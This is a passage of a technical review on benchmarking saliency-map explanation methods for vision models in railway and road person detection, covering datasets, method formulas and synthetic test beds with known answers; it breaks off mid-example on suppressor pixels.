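# Benchmarking explanation methods for vision models in safety-critical perception

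## Perception models, explanations and why they are compared

An explanation method for a vision model takes a trained neural network and an image, and reports which parts of the image the network's output depended on. Different methods can give conflicting results for the same network and image, so researchers have built benchmarks to compare them. These comparisons are useful for cars and trains, where somebody has to decide whether a camera system that detects people is safe enough to run.

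TU Dresden's *New project* (2023) introduced the German research project XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations) with two questions. Can an autonomous train tell with enough certainty whether an irregularity in its camera image is a shadow or a child playing on the tracks? And how can the people who assess its safety be sure that the system is not overconfident? Germany's Federal Railway Authority funds XRAISE from 2024 to 2026 to find out how explanation methods can improve the safety evaluation of AI. The project's results include a benchmark on traffic signs and experiments with people, such as Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) and *When more precision is worse* (2026).

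The assessor cannot tell from test results alone whether the network distinguishes a child from a shadow for a reason that will still hold on the next stretch of line. A network may label every test image correctly because all the children in those images stood in bright sunshine, and then fail at dusk.

As Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues explain in *OSDaR23* (2023), a driverless metro runs in a closed system and needs no obstacle detection, whereas a mainline train meets level crossings and unfenced track. The mainline train needs about five times the braking distance of a road vehicle and cannot swerve. In the figures the paper collects, human drivers spot a person at a median distance of 240 meters, and at less than 60 meters at night. A camera system that replaces the driver therefore has to detect people who fill very little of the image.

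### What a perception model puts out

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, here mostly camera images, into information a vehicle can act on. A classification model assigns one label to the whole image, such as "speed limit 50" for a cropped photograph of a sign. An object detection model draws a rectangular box around each object and labels it. A segmentation model assigns each pixel to a class such as road, rail or person.

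*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main designs for detectors. One-stage detectors predict labels and boxes in a single pass, while two-stage detectors first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. Two-stage detectors are slower but usually more accurate.

Most of these systems are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds strongly where its pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies new filters to those responses, so later layers cover larger areas and more complex shapes at a coarser resolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list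 of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's numbers with a weighted mix of the numbers from all patches, a step called attention. Both designs can have many millions of weights, and nobody can read them line by line like an ordinary program.

The outputs come with confidence scores. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax formula converts these into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. With raw scores of 2 for "child" and 1 for "shadow", the confidence in "child" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the raw scores matters, so 12 and 11 give the same 0.73. Although the result looks like a probability, the formula does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.73 are right 73 times in 100, which is why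 overconfidence is a concern.

The fit of a detected box is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a human annotator has drawn a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a child, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a hit under the common threshold of 0.5 but as a miss under 0.75. Average precision (AP), the standard summary score for detectors, is calculated by ranking the detector's boxes by confidence and averaging the share of boxes that are hits over rising shares of objects found. "AP@50" means AP with the IoU threshold at 0.5.

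### Faithful maps and plausible maps

These numbers don't show why a model produced a given result. The standard ISO 22989, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies to railways, defines explainability as the ability of a system to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The methods in this field mostly identify such factors by analyzing a trained network without changing it. Railway engineers already use such methods on production-grade models, such as networks that detect wayside signals.

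Explanation methods for images usually produce a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region an importance score and is displayed as a heat map over the image. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what these maps are for. A map might be meant to explain why a model predicted "child", or why it predicted "child" rather than "shadow", and the right map for the first question may be wrong for the second.

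Faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties of a map. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires the map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would expect or find convincing. In practice, as *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes, a map looks plausible when many of its important pixels lie on the object, and several scores count how many fall inside a region that a human has drawn.

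An image can look like a convincing explanation of a network's output without depending on the network at all. An edge detector, for example, is a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. Run on a photograph of a child on the track, it traces the child's outline, and a viewer who took the result for a saliency map could easily find it convincing. Yet the filter has no access to the network, so it would produce the same picture whether the network was well trained or had random weights. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that such a filter would still do well on a popular score that checks whether a map's highest-ranked pixel lies on the object.

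They also constructed the opposite case, a faithful map that looks wrong. Their linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the product of weight and pixel value is exactly what each pixel contributed. They trained it on handwritten digits, then changed the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits until that pixel made the largest contribution in every image. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to zero.

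This example is a good argument against judging maps by their appearance, but the corner is not relevant to every explanation. It adds the same amount to every digit's raw score, and only differences between raw scores determine which digit the model predicts. The corner therefore helps explain the raw score for 7, but not why the model predicts 7 rather than 1. A benchmark has to specify which output a map should be faithful to.

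An assessor can therefore read a single map in two ways. If it highlights the child, the network may have used the child, or it may have used something else that the explanation method failed to show. If it highlights the gravel beside the child, either the network or the explanation method may be at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, warns that a wrong guess can make users distrust a sound model or, worse, trust a flawed one more. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) similarly uses the example of a judge relying on a model's prediction of reoffending to argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

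### Shortcuts and unfamiliar images

Above all, people hope saliency maps will reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that helps the model there but has no lasting link to the correct answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background correlates with the type of bird, so a network can sort them by the background alone. A network that relies on such a correlation has learned a shortcut. Ordinary tests can miss this because test images often come from the same source as the training images. Researchers therefore build test sets that break the correlation, a design that *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes for classification.

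The publishers of OSDaR23, a set of railway recordings from Hamburg, blurred the faces in it for privacy. In *RailGoerl24*, a later collection, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) left their actors' faces unaltered because a network trained on blurred faces might learn to detect the blur instead of the human being. They call such a network a "Clever Hans" predictor, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They expect explanation methods to expose such networks. That is perhaps optimistic, because even a perfectly faithful map of the locations a network relies on would highlight the head whether the network had learned to detect the blur or the face.

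Using the background is not always a mistake. *ContextShift* (2026) notes that surroundings both improve and bias detection, and cites experiments in which changing only the background suppressed detections. It may be sensible for a network to use rails to help find a person between them. Whether this is dangerous depends on what happens when the surroundings change, which an explanation map of a single image cannot show.

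Such changes are a form of domain shift, a difference between the images used to check a model or metric and the images it is later applied to. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, measured what may be its effect on a detector. Trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the detector reached an AP@50 of 54.5 for persons in railway scenes, and 71.2 after further training on railway images. Because people look much the same on a platform as elsewhere, Bätz and colleagues suspect that the railway's visual conditions explain the difference. Similarly, a ranking of explanation methods obtained on everyday photographs may not carry over to images of a person far down the line in the rain.

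### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark of explanation methods has five parts: a model to explain, a set of images, the explanation methods under comparison, at least one metric that scores each explanation map, and a rule for combining the scores into a ranking. Changing any of these can change which method ranks first. The metric offers the widest choice, since Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics in the literature into 41 groups.

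The rule for combining scores gets less attention, but it can change which method ranks first. In a made-up example, method A scores 0.90 for how much of its map falls on the object and 0.30 for how well it predicts the effect of removing pixels, while method B scores 0.60 and 0.55. A plain average puts A ahead, 0.600 to 0.575, but counting the second score double puts B ahead, 0.567 to 0.500.

The central difficulty in benchmarking explanation methods is that no one knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary trained network. Annotators can grade a detector by drawing boxes around the people in an image, but they cannot draw the correct saliency map in the same way, because it depends on the network as well as the image. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*,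 regard it as the obstacle to accurate evaluation. They work around it with a test bed, a model and dataset built so that the right explanation is known, or nearly known, in advance. The main alternative is to alter the image where the map is brightest and measure how the output changes. Both approaches have weaknesses, which much of the literature debates.

### Road and rail datasets

A lack of public images of people and obstacles is less of a bottleneck than it used to be, even for railways, where track access is hard to get.

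| Dataset | Material | What the labels mark |
|---|---|---|
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 time steps in 45 subsequences, from cameras, lidar and radar | 204,091 annotations in 20 classes, including persons, signals and tracks |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 camera frames in 61 sequences | 33,556 boxes around persons |
| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images for objects and tracks, 740 for vegetation | Seven object classes, rails, low and high vegetation |
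| JAAD | 346 road clips of 5 to 15 seconds | Boxes and behavior of pedestrians and drivers |
| PIE | Over 6 hours of road video, 1,842 pedestrians | Boxes, behavior and crossing intention |

RailGoerl24, which XRAISE helped to fund, is the dataset closest to the case of a child on the track. Amateur actors, including children, walked across the rails and lay down on them at a test center in Görlitz. For their safety, the train always moved away from them. All filming took place on one day, with no night scenes. OSDaR23 covers real stations and more kinds of objects, but very unevenly, with 73,421 annotations of persons and 14 of motorcycles. Its successor, OSDaR26, has about ten times as many time steps. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) describes a further 88 minutes of annotated recordings, which the rail infrastructure company DB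 InfraGO offers on request.

The two road datasets are instead meant for predicting what pedestrians will do. For *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016) cut clips from about 240 hours of driving and drew boxes only around road users who interact with the driver or need the driver's attention. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) designed the later set, described in *PIE*, for estimating intentions and predicting paths. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* lists over 300,000 labeled frames. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), most pedestrians in JAAD cross or are about to, while most in PIE do not. A model that always predicted "crossing" would therefore score fairly well on JAAD but poorly on PIE.

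RAIL-BENCH comes closest to a formal contest, with five challenges, hidden test answers and public scoreboards. It scores objects by AP and vegetation by IoU. For rails it reports ChamferAP, LineAP and their average. ChamferAP judges each predicted line as a whole, while LineAP, a new measure, cuts each rail into short segments and checks their position and angle. All of these scores measure the detector's output. The labels in the five datasets record where a person stands or what a pedestrian does, not what a network relied on. A researcher who grades a saliency map against a person box from RailGoerl24 therefore has to assume, or show by other means, that the network used the person.

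## How saliency methods compute their maps

Some explanation methods use the network's internal calculations, while others only alter the image and measure how the output changes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) calls a method model-agnostic if it works on any network without access to its internal calculations.

Most saliency methods for classifiers take an image *x* and a class such as "child", and score each pixel or region by its effect on *f*(*x*), the network's raw score or confidence for that class. A forward pass runs the network once from image to output, and a backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute gradients. The number of passes per map matters because a benchmark may need maps for thousands of images.

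### Gradients and SmoothGrad

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel's value changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the raw score for "child" from 2.00 to 2.03, the gradient is about 3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed in 2013 to use these gradients as a saliency map:

score of pixel *i* = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all pixels, but the maps usually look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause by adding imperceptible noise to a photograph. The network's prediction stayed the same, but the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably. They concluded that the gradient at one image is less meaningful than the average gradient over similar images.

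SmoothGrad computes this average from *n* copies of the image, each with different random noise:

score of pixel *i* = (1/*n*) × Σₖ ∂*f*(*x* + noiseₖ) / ∂*x*ᵢ

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the noise added to the image had a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies, so a map takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

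A cleaner map may not be more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might matter to the network. The added noise also pushes some pixels out of the valid range. Half of all random draws make a pure white pixel brighter than white, a value that no training image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such values, and puts its proportion as high as 12.62%.

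### Integrated gradients and the reference image

Averaging over noisy copies does little to fix saturation, another weakness of gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

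Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image *x*′ that stands for the absence of any object, usually a black one. It blends the reference gradually into the real image and accumulates the gradients along the way:

score of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The scores of all pixels should add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so developers can check whether they have used enough steps by comparing the two values.

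Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify integrated gradients because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation method from a badly behaved network. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical maps. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claim with four different sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The axioms do not determine which reference image to use.

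The choice of reference has serious consequences for perception. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so a pixel that matches the reference always scores zero. With a black reference, a black coat scores zero even if the network's output depends entirely on it.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, measured how much the reference and the path matter. Several recent methods use an image generator to turn the photograph back into noise, then integrate along the generator's curved path from that noise to the photograph. Their inventors reported large gains over the black reference, but they had changed the reference and the path at the same time. Kavak and Wachinger varied them separately on three photograph collections, using a convolutional network and a transformer. The table gives two of their nine metrics.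 The deletion metric is the network's average confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are removed step by step, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lay on the object.

| Reference | Path | Deletion score | Top pixel on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight | 0.264 | 70.9% |
| Noise from the generator PixelDiT | Curved | 0.136 | 79.2% |
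| The same noise | Straight | 0.137 | 79.4% |
| The same noise, swapped between photographs | Straight | 0.125 | 79.6% |
| One random noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 80.6% |
| One random noise image | Average of 16 random paths | 0.099 | 84.3% |
| 16 random noise images | Average of 16 straight paths | 0.090 | 85.1% |

Replacing the black reference image with random noise halved the deletion score of integrated gradients, and using the generator did not reduce it further. With the black reference, integrated gradients did slightly worse on this metric than the plain gradient, which scored 0.254.

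The path matters less because it cannot change the total of the scores. Suppose a network multiplies two pixel values, and both go from 0 to 1. A straight path gives each pixel a score of 0.5. If the first pixel changes completely before the second one starts, the scores are 0 and 1. Either way they add up to 1, so a different path only moves credit between pixels that the network uses in combination.

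Kavak and Wachinger's own method, with 16 noise images, performed best, but their deletion test may favor it. They replaced removed pixels with the dataset's mean color. For ImageNet, their largest dataset, that color is close to the mid-gray around which their noise varies, so the reference and the replacement value are nearly the same. This cannot explain the whole gain, because the share of top pixels on the object also rose, and measuring that share doesn't involve removing pixels.

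### Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, does not trace the output all the way back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to complex shapes but still have a position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network forward and store every channel *A*ᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
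2. Compute the gradient of the class's raw score for each cell of each channel, and average it over the *Z* cells of the channel. The result is the channel's weight, αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*A*ᵏ.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels, and set negative results to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).
4. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they respond with 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they respond with 1 and 5 scores −0.5, which the method sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes, so the map does not show what counted against "child".

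Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass to compute a map. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), which compares image segments chosen by people and by explanation methods, reports that Grad-CAM was by far the most frequently used method in earlier user studies.

A map computed from the last layer is coarse. As Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, that layer typically has 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A distant person 20 pixels tall can fit inside a single cell, and enlarging the map then spreads that cell's score over the surrounding track. Even the cell's location is approximate, since its response can depend on pixels well outside its square. Averaging the gradients loses further information. If a channel supports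 "child" in one place and counts against it in another, the two effects may cancel out.

Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 × 56, but their maps are noisier. Domeniconi and colleagues multiplied the maps of several layers to try to get fine detail with less noise. For a variant called Grad-CAM++, this raised the score on their own combined metric from 0.37 to 0.51 on the convolutional network ResNet18, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny.

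Eigen-CAM, which Muhammad and Yeasin published in 2020, uses no gradients. It treats the responses at each cell as a list of numbers and finds the pattern across channels that accounts for the most strength in these responses, the first principal component. A cell's score is the strength of this pattern there. The calculation doesn't use the class, so a photograph of a child and a dog gets the same map for "child" as for "dog".

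### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the output score, which it treats as a quantity of relevance, and distributes this backward through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ] × *R*ₖ

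Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit *k* in the next layer, and *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k*. If unit *k* has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, it passes 4 and 2 back to them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. With contributions of 3 and −2, the same unit passes back 18 and −12. Practitioners therefore add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently, and often use different rules for different layers. A new type of layer, such as a transformer's attention layer, needs its own rule.

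LRP maps also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks with the same output for every input and showed that LRP gives different explanations for them. Whether this is a flaw depends on the map's purpose. For an assessor who cares only about how the system behaves, two systems that always behave alike should have the same explanation.

### Occlusion and RISE

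Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus described in 2014, is probably the easiest method to understand. It covers a square of the image with a plain color, runs the network again, and records how far the output falls.

score of square *P* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *P* covered)

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) divides this drop by the area of the square and averages the results where squares overlap. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 16 pixels gives 13 × 13 positions, so the map takes 169 forward passes plus one for the original image. Smaller squares give finer maps but need more passes.

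Covering one square at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If a network can recognize a person from either the head or the legs, covering only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero even though the network relies on them. The color of the square also matters, because a gray square on a railway track may itself look like an obstacle.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), covers many places at once. It generates thousands of random masks, each of which keeps some parts of the image and blacks out the rest. It then adds up the masks, weighting each by the network's output for the masked image:

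score of pixel *i* = Σₖ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ₖ) × *M*ₖ(*i*)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and *M*ₖ(*i*) is 1 if mask *k* keeps pixel *i* and 0 if the mask hides it. Dividing the score by the number of masks that keep the pixel gives the average output when that pixel is visible. The random choice of masks adds noise, which shrinks with more masks.

With this average, a patch of sky with no influence still scores about 0.4 if the network's mean output over all masks is 0.4. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) corrects the formula so that unimportant pixels score close to zero. It also adds a version that computes a separate map for each color, which is useful for road signs. Another extension, D-RISE, adapts the method to object detectors.

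### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the network near one image with a model simple enough to read. It first divides the image into segments of similar color, often called superpixels. It then hides random sets of segments, records the network's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

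Each *z* is 1 if its segment is visible and 0 if not. Samples that resemble the original image count more in the fit. The weight *w*ⱼ becomes the score of segment *j*. A common implementation uses 1,000 samples, each of which requires a forward pass. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* (2023) applies the method to networks that classify signs.

A LIME map depends heavily on choices unrelated to the network, such as how the image is divided into segments. LIME gives each segment a single weight, so if a segment contains both a child's leg and the gravel behind it, the map cannot separate them, however many samples are used. Different random samples also give somewhat different maps, and LIME's linear model cannot represent the effect of segments that matter only in combination.

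Kernel SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), deals with combinations through the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Here the players are patches of the image. Suppose that a network's output is 0.1 with patches A and B both hidden, 0.6 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible, and 0.9 with both. Revealing A first adds 0.5, and revealing it after B adds 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

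A: (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55

B: (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between the full image and the fully hidden one. Occlusion would give A 0.6 and B 0.3, which add up to 0.9 because occlusion double-counts the benefit of having both patches.

For *m* patches, the general formula averages over every set *S* of the other patches:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

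Here |*S*| is the number of patches in the set and *f*(*S*) is the output when only those patches are visible. Fifty patches have more than 10¹⁵ subsets, far too many to evaluate. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the fit would return the exact Shapley values if it included every subset. The fit must also match the output for the fully hidden and the fully visible image. In the example, the values for A and B must therefore sum to 0.8. Alone, A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.2, and the fit splits the remaining 0.1 equally, which again gives 0.55 and 0.25.

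Shapley values are still only one reasonable way to divide credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs set to 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the result. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the result stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. Disagreement between two methods in a benchmark therefore does not show that either one is wrong.

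In practice, sampling error and the choice of segments can matter more than these theoretical differences. Domeniconi and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 photographs and four networks using their combined metric, where higher is better. LIME scored 0.14 to 0.26, Kernel SHAP 0.18 to 0.25, and integrated gradients 0.17 to 0.44.

### XRAI and PRISM

The traffic-sign benchmark *XAIEV* (2025) compares Grad-CAM and LIME with two less common methods. XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019), computes integrated gradients with both a black and a white reference, which reduces the problem of the black coat. It also divides the image into overlapping segments at several scales, ranks them by their average score, and adds them to the map one at a time. The segment borders come from the colors in the image, not from the network, so an XRAI map can trace the outline of a sign neatly even if the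 network used only part of the sign.

Szandała (2021) introduced PRISM in *TorchPRISM* to compare features across several images. PRISM collects the last convolutional layer's responses for a batch of images, finds the three strongest principal components, and displays them as red, green and blue. It then enlarges the result and sharpens it with the responses of earlier layers. Regions with the same color have similar features, but colors cannot be compared across batches.

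Like Eigen-CAM, PRISM ignores the class. Szandała and Maciejewski (2022), in *PRISM*, say its biggest setback is that it doesn't measure importance. In their example photograph of a dog beside a mushroom, PRISM highlights both, although the network's top answers are all breeds or relatives of dogs. A benchmark that ranks pixels also has to reduce PRISM's three color values for each pixel to a single score, and the ranking may depend on how it does so.

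### Costs and settings

The number of passes is only a rough guide to computing time. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) reports that, for speed-limit signs, each map took an average of 0.41 seconds with Grad-CAM, 18 seconds with integrated gradients and 80 seconds with SmoothGrad. Eigen-CAM took 89 seconds even though it needs no backward pass, presumably because finding the principal component is slow. In the table below, "F" means forward passes, "B" means backward passes, and the figures are typical values.

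| Method | Needs network internals | Passes per image | Resolution | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | 1 F, 1 B | Pixel | Signed or absolute values |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 50 F, 50 B | Pixel | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 20–300 F and B | Pixel | Reference image, path, steps |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 1 F, part of 1 B | Cells of the chosen layer | Layer |
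| Eigen-CAM | Yes | 1 F | Cells of the chosen layer | Layer |
| LRP | Yes | 1 F, 1 B | Pixel | Rule for each layer |
| Occlusion | No | Hundreds of F | Size and step of the square | Square, step, replacement value |
| RISE | No | Thousands of F | Grid of the masks | Number and grid of masks, replacement value |
| LIME | No | About 1,000 F | Segment | Segments, samples, replacement value |
| Kernel SHAP | No | Hundreds to thousands of F | Segment | Segments, samples, replacement value |
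| XRAI | Yes | Integrated gradients twice | Segment | Reference images, segment scales |
| PRISM | Yes | 1 F | Last layer, sharpened by earlier ones | Layer, images in the batch |

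## Simple models and synthetic images with known answers

Disagreement between two explanation methods does not show that either is wrong, so researchers also test the methods in cases where they already know what the network relies on. Such cases are rare among networks trained on street photographs, so researchers build simpler ones.

Wojciech Samek, who helped develop one such test bed, said in an article by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD that because the team controls both the image and the question the network has to answer, "we know exactly what the model has to look at".

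How well researchers know the correct explanation depends on how they design the test. If they write a network's weights by hand, they can work out what each output depends on. If they train a network on artificial images, they know which pixels carry information about the label, but they have to assume that the network uses those pixels. If they plant a shortcut in real photographs, they have to check whether the network learned it.

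### Networks written by hand

In software engineering, a unit test checks that one small piece of a program works correctly. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanation methods in *XAI-Units*. They set the weights of several small networks by hand, giving each a single kind of behavior, and worked out which scores a good method should give. The inputs are rows of numbers rather than images. One network computes a weighted sum. A second network has an input that can cancel the effect of another, much as a doctor learns little from a normal temperature if the patient has just taken fever medicine.

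On the weighted sum, all the methods had errors at or close to zero, including integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Another test included inputs that add the same amount to the raw score of every class. These inputs cannot change the softmax output, so a good method should give them no importance. Integrated gradients passed, but DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an error of 62.9, where zero is perfect. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalization step to the wrong kind of output. After they corrected this, the error fell to zero. Without a known answer, the bug would probably have looked like a weakness of DeepLIFT.

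Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, wrote a convolutional network for images by hand. It recognizes patterns of 6 × 6 pixels and assigns a class according to where they appear. One class requires a pattern at both of two positions, another at exactly one of two, and another at none of four. The network does this with very simple units:

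- "A and B" adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.
- "A or B" adds its two inputs and caps the result at 1.
- "Not A" outputs 1 minus its input.

Brandt and colleagues find the correct map for an image by tracing influence back from the class score to the pixels. The weights show what the output depends on, but not how to divide the credit among the inputs. Brandt and colleagues give both inputs of an "and" unit the full influence, and split it between the active inputs of an "or" unit. A Shapley value would instead give each input of the "and" unit half, and occlusion would give both active inputs of the "or" unit zero. Lee and colleagues also chose how to divide credit when they calculated most of their correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero.

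The table shows some of the results for 14 methods. Precision is roughly the share of marked importance that falls on pixels that actually contribute. Recall is one minus the average error on those pixels, so even a blank map scores above zero. "For" and "against" refer to pixels that raise or lower the score of the correct class.

| Method | Precision, for | Recall, for | Precision, against | Recall, against |
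|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backward, were fairly good at finding pixels that supported the class, but they also wrongly marked many pixels as counting against it. Grad-CAM's perfect precision for negative pixels is an artifact, because its maps contain no negative values and the formula gives 1 for any such map.

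The test bed favors integrated gradients. In these images a pattern is absent when its pixels are black, so a black reference image is exactly right for classes that require a pattern. The correct map also varies from pixel to pixel, which probably puts LIME and Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage because they score whole segments.

None of the methods fully explained the class that requires a pattern to be absent. This could matter for trains. A network classifies a track as clear partly because it detects no obstacle, and it is unclear what a saliency map should highlight in that case.

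Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend the approach to a hand-designed vision transformer in *BEAM*, presented in August 2026 and recorded at TU Delft. They report the same imbalance between positive and negative pixels and the same failure to explain absence. They also find that explanation methods misrepresent non-linear relationships and highlight every copy of a pattern even when only some copies affect the output.

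### Suppressor pixels

Small trained networks are closer to the networks used in vehicles, and the traffic-sign benchmark XAIEV includes one called SimpleCNN. Researchers design the images so that they know what a trained network should use. However, knowing which pixels carry information about the label does not fully determine which pixels a good network will use.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show why with two variables, which one can think of as two pixels. Pixel 1 lies on a traffic sign and records the sign's own brightness *s* plus some glare *d*. Pixel 2 lies on the wall beside the sign and records only the glare:

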